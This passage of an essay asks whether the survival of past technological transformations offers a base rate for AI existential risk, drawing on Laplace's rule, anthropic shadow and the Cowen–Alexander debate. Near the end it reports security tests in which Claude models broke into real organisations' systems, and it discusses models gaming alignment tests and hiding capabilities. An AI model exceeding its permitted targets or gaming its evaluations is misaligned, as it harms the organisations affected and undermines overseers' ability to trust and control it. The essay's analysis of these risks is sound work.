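The essay's central point is right about the Luddites and the foragers of Britain, but the details are less reliable. Ten thousand years is too long for the height evidence from Europe, where body size had largely recovered well before modern times. The search for further cases relies on asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and then whether each plausibly harmed most people at first, which the essay acknowledges was a leading question. Even a history full of bad transitions supports worry about the coming decades more than it supports the argument for existential risk, because a bad transition is not the same as an existential catastrophe.

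One argument against pausing AI is that major technologies have always ended some people's world while creating another. A band of hunter-gatherers could reasonably have seen farming as an existential risk, and many of their cultures did disappear. But the band was only a small part of the world, and most of us are glad that farming happened. On this view, humans are also only part of what matters. If AIs one day live rich lives of their own, a world that belongs mostly to them could be as good a successor to ours as farming societies were to foraging ones. People who make this argument can still hope for peaceful coexistence and think it would be terrible if AIs turned violent.

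The argument is consistent, but it gives up the reassurance that Schlott and Huddleston offer. If AI is to us what farmers were to Britain's foragers, people alive today have excellent reason to be afraid. The argument also requires a different idea of catastrophe, under which human extinction could be fine if the AIs are happy afterwards. Bostrom's definition allows this because intelligent life originating on Earth could include AIs.

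Even then, the comparison with farming works only if AIs can have lives that go well or badly. The farmers who replaced Britain's foragers could enjoy a meal and love their children, so they could benefit from the change. Nobody knows yet whether AIs could benefit in this way.

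## What do past transformations tell us about AI?

Humanity survived both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whatever they did to the people who lived through them. Optimists treat this record as a *base rate*, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in past cases of the same kind, and conclude that humanity will probably survive AI too. But two cases are very little evidence for that conclusion.

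### Two out of two

One simple way to get a probability from a short record is the rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to work out the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has gone wrong *f* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it goes wrong next time at

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no failures in two trials, this comes to 1/4. A perfect record turns into a one-in-four chance of disaster.

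The rule starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of surviving twice is (1 − *p*)². That is 81% for a rate of 10% but only 1% for a rate of 90%, so two survivals make the high rates much less likely. Averaging all the possible rates, each weighted by its chance of surviving twice, gives exactly 1/4.

Nobody should believe the 1/4 estimate, because much of it comes from the rule's implausible starting point. Before any trials, the rule gives 1/2, so the first farmers would have had to expect a 50% chance that farming would end humanity. It's more useful to ask which failure rates the record rules out, and it rules out very few. At a failure rate of 78% per transition, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving both, so we can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. The record also barely distinguishes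 a 1% risk from a 10% risk, since humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving both transitions at 1% and an 81% chance at 10%.

People who appeal to history often have more than two cases in mind. If there have been a hundred major inventions and none of them killed everyone, the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. We can also exclude failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. This is much more reassuring, though a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still means 80 million expected deaths.

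All these figures assume that the trials are comparable and independent, which they aren't. The bicycle could not have caused human extinction, so surviving it is no evidence about the risk from technologies that could. Even early farming was a weak test, because people in Australia would have been unaffected if every farmer in the Middle East had starved. Steam engines, railways and steel mills were all parts of industrialisation, so counting them separately counts one survival three times. This is the bundling problem again, and here different ways of grouping the same events can move the answer from 25% to 1%.

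### Nobody left to write the history

Even a long record of surviving past transformations may be worthless as evidence about the risk of future ones. Historians will always find that their species survived, whether survival was nearly certain or a fluke. This would be a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). For events that would certainly kill everyone, they concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Among 200 such planets, an average of 100 would have an eruption in one period, and people would survive on only ten of those. That leaves 110 inhabited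 planets, of which ten, or one in 11, have an eruption in their history. Eruptions are therefore 5.5 times rarer in the survivors' histories than across all 200 planets.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes the record misleading. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and argues that the two effects cancel out. Take a planet that has lasted 22 periods with two eruptions, neither of them fatal. If *p* is the chance of an eruption and *q* is the chance of surviving one, the probability of any particular history like this is

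*p*² × (1 − *p*)²⁰ × *q*²

The last factor doesn't depend on *p*, so it doesn't affect which value of *p* fits best. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 tosses, so the best estimate of *p* is 2 in 22, or one in 11, the same rate the survivors observe. If the true rate were one in two, the planet would have had about a one-in-500,000 chance of lasting that long.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, so she faces no selection effect and can estimate the risk in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, so it would be strange if he had to reach a different answer just because he is Jack.

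This seems right, although it depends a little on how we reason about our place in the universe. In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post that shares the paper's title, Lukas Finnveden suggested that something like the selection effect probably returns if we compare ourselves only with people at the same stage of their civilisation's history. But he called this choice "wild", and nobody seems to have argued for it.

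With only two transitions, the dispute hardly matters. Laplace's rule stays at its starting point of 1/2 if our survival is not evidence, and gives 1/4 if Thomas is right, but neither number is useful. The dispute matters a great deal for the hundred inventions, where the choice is between 1/2 and about 1%. A selection effect also can't stop us from observing a disaster that kills only half of humanity. Neither transition caused one, which is mildly reassuring, since a process that sometimes kills everyone would presumably kill half of us fairly often.

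### Inventions or species?

The hundred inventions are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that we treat as the same kind of thing. It isn't obvious that AI belongs in it, and a 2023 exchange between two bloggers shows how much depends on whether it does.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would lead to. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Hitler and Mao, and Cowen would still choose it "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and thinks every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI while also working on AI safety, and he has funded some of that work.

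In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) summarizes this reasoning as the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. He asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Having no idea what was about to happen would not reassure us. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as buying uranium or converting us to their religion, wouldn't justify giving "they kill everyone" a 1% chance. That estimate assumes all hundred possibilities are equally likely, and we could halve it just by thinking of another hundred.

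Alexander is right about this, and Cowen abandons his own agnosticism when he forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. People can also know something about a technology's dangers without knowing how it will affect society. In 1950, engineers could say which reactors might melt down, even though nobody knew what nuclear power would do to politics by 2050.

Alexander argues that to rely on a base rate instead, Cowen would need to show why his reference class is the right one. Alexander imagines someone arguing that a hundred major inventions since agriculture have failed to kill humanity, so the rate is about 0%. He replies that about a dozen times, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the rate is about 100%. He doesn't believe this second number, and his own estimate of the chance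 of extinction from AI was 33%. He uses it to show that anyone can play "reference class tennis" by picking a class that supports their view.

### What happened to the other humans

The claim about successor species is weakly supported. All human species except *Homo sapiens* have disappeared, but nobody has found a dozen cases in which a smarter species wiped out the one before it.

In some cases, the older species may have slowly evolved into the newer one. It then vanishes from the fossil record because anthropologists change its name, not because anyone killed it. In other cases, the two species coexisted for a long time. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* overlapped in East Africa for about half a million years. *Homo erectus* was still living on Java roughly 110,000 years ago, long after our own species had appeared in Africa.

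The Neanderthals are the best example for Alexander's side, since they died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. But their brains were as big as ours, and it isn't clear that they were less intelligent. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed to their extinction. Modern humans also partly absorbed the groups they replaced by having children with them. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in Oceania and the Philippines get several percent from another extinct group, the Denisovans.

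None of this is very comforting. Contributing 2% of your successors' DNA isn't much of a survival, and humans can't interbreed with AI. The living great apes are arguably a better comparison. Chimpanzees and gorillas have survived alongside a much more intelligent species, but every kind of great ape except us is endangered, and their future depends on what we decide. Still, the record includes long coexistence and absorption as well as replacement, so the rate of replacement is a lot less than 100%.

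### If nothing stays the same anyway

Alexander never answers Cowen's best point, which is that "ongoing stasis" isn't an available choice. Cowen thinks that Americans born after the Second World War have lived in an unusual bubble, with relative safety and no radical technological change, and that this is ending whatever anyone does about AI. If so, refusing AI would mean facing an uncertain future without its benefits, which might include help with other existential risks.

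Like AI Impacts' question about baselines, this is a good objection to anyone who compares AI with a world that stays like 2023 forever. But it doesn't follow that we should develop AI at full speed, because there are many options between that and stasis. Cowen dismissed one of them, international cooperation, arguing that countries couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization. But developers can also slow down by themselves. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. And if the world is going to be unstable anyway, that could be a reason to avoid adding another danger now. Cowen's point can't settle which choice is safer, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

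### Speed, work and aims

To decide whether AI belongs with printing and steam, we need to know how it differs from them. Three proposed differences seem especially important.

Farming took about six thousand years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, and industrialisation took generations, which gave people time to notice that their cities were filthy and build sewers. AI might transform the world in years, because it can help to improve itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks this could become an issue once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company said in August that it had not reached that threshold, but expressed less confidence about this. METR, which evaluates AI models, was more doubtful, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated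 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The usual reply is that better models don't instantly change the world, because hospitals, courts and grid operators adopt new tools slowly. Garfinkel found that earlier general purpose technologies were also adopted slowly. A fast technology could also speed up defenses against it. Both replies are reasonable, but a dangerous system could do harm before hospitals adopt it. The worry is that we will make mistakes faster than we can correct them, which wouldn't be a concern if an equally large change were spread over three centuries.

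Another difference is that people may no longer be needed as workers. Landowners needed farmhands and factory owners needed operators, so the rich and powerful depended on ordinary people even when those people had little power. This is part of why British wages eventually caught up. Horses show what can happen when that dependence ends. As tractors and lorries replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

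Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can vote and own shares in the companies that automate their work. Societies also mostly look after pensioners, who don't work. People have found new jobs after every earlier wave of machines, although that is less reassuring if AI can do the new jobs too. Mass unemployment would be an existential catastrophe only if people also permanently lost their political power and property. That could happen, but it is a separate claim about power that needs its own argument.

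The most important difference is that AI systems may pursue aims of their own. Steam engines killed many people, but never by trying to get around their operators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

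It is not clear that the models were pursuing aims of their own, since the testers had asked for hacking and the models hacked the wrong targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complains that the company initially wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

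A sceptic could add that earlier transformations also involved organisations with their own aims, such as companies and armies, and humanity coped. But companies and armies consist of people, who need food and air and sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems became far more capable than we are and wanted something incompatible with our survival, we would be in the situation Ngo's strong form describes. That is a serious argument for risk, but it depends on claims about what the systems want and can do.

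None of these dangers requires a large impact. An AI that runs in a single laboratory and is secretly designing a pathogen to kill everyone has no impact until it succeeds, but it is far more dangerous than an AI that doubles everyone's income by doing what people ask. At most, a large impact hints that AI might also be fast, replace workers or have its own aims, and we don't need that hint once we can check for those properties directly.

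### Looking at the systems themselves

Base rates are most useful when we can't examine the thing we are worried about. An insurer that knows only a driver's age has to rely on statistics about other drivers, but it should give more weight to the driver's own record once there is one. Similarly, direct evidence about AI can quickly outweigh a base rate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that you estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe, then get a test result that is ten times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Your estimate should fall to about 3%. If you start at 1% and get an equally strong result in the other direction, your estimate should rise to about 9%.

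In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the break-ins, not because of any new evidence about the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed this part of the company's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its evidence was far from good enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

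That is a far better reason for reassurance than any base rate, because a model that can't do what a catastrophe requires won't cause one, whether we class it with bicycles or with *Homo erectus*. The review was fairly lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. The company could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Unfortunately, this kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve, and a judgment about the models of July 2026 is little evidence about a future AI capable of transforming the world. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities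 relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Studying the models' goals is harder still. As Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. These gaps are serious, and studying past technologies such as the plough and the steam engine can't fill them.
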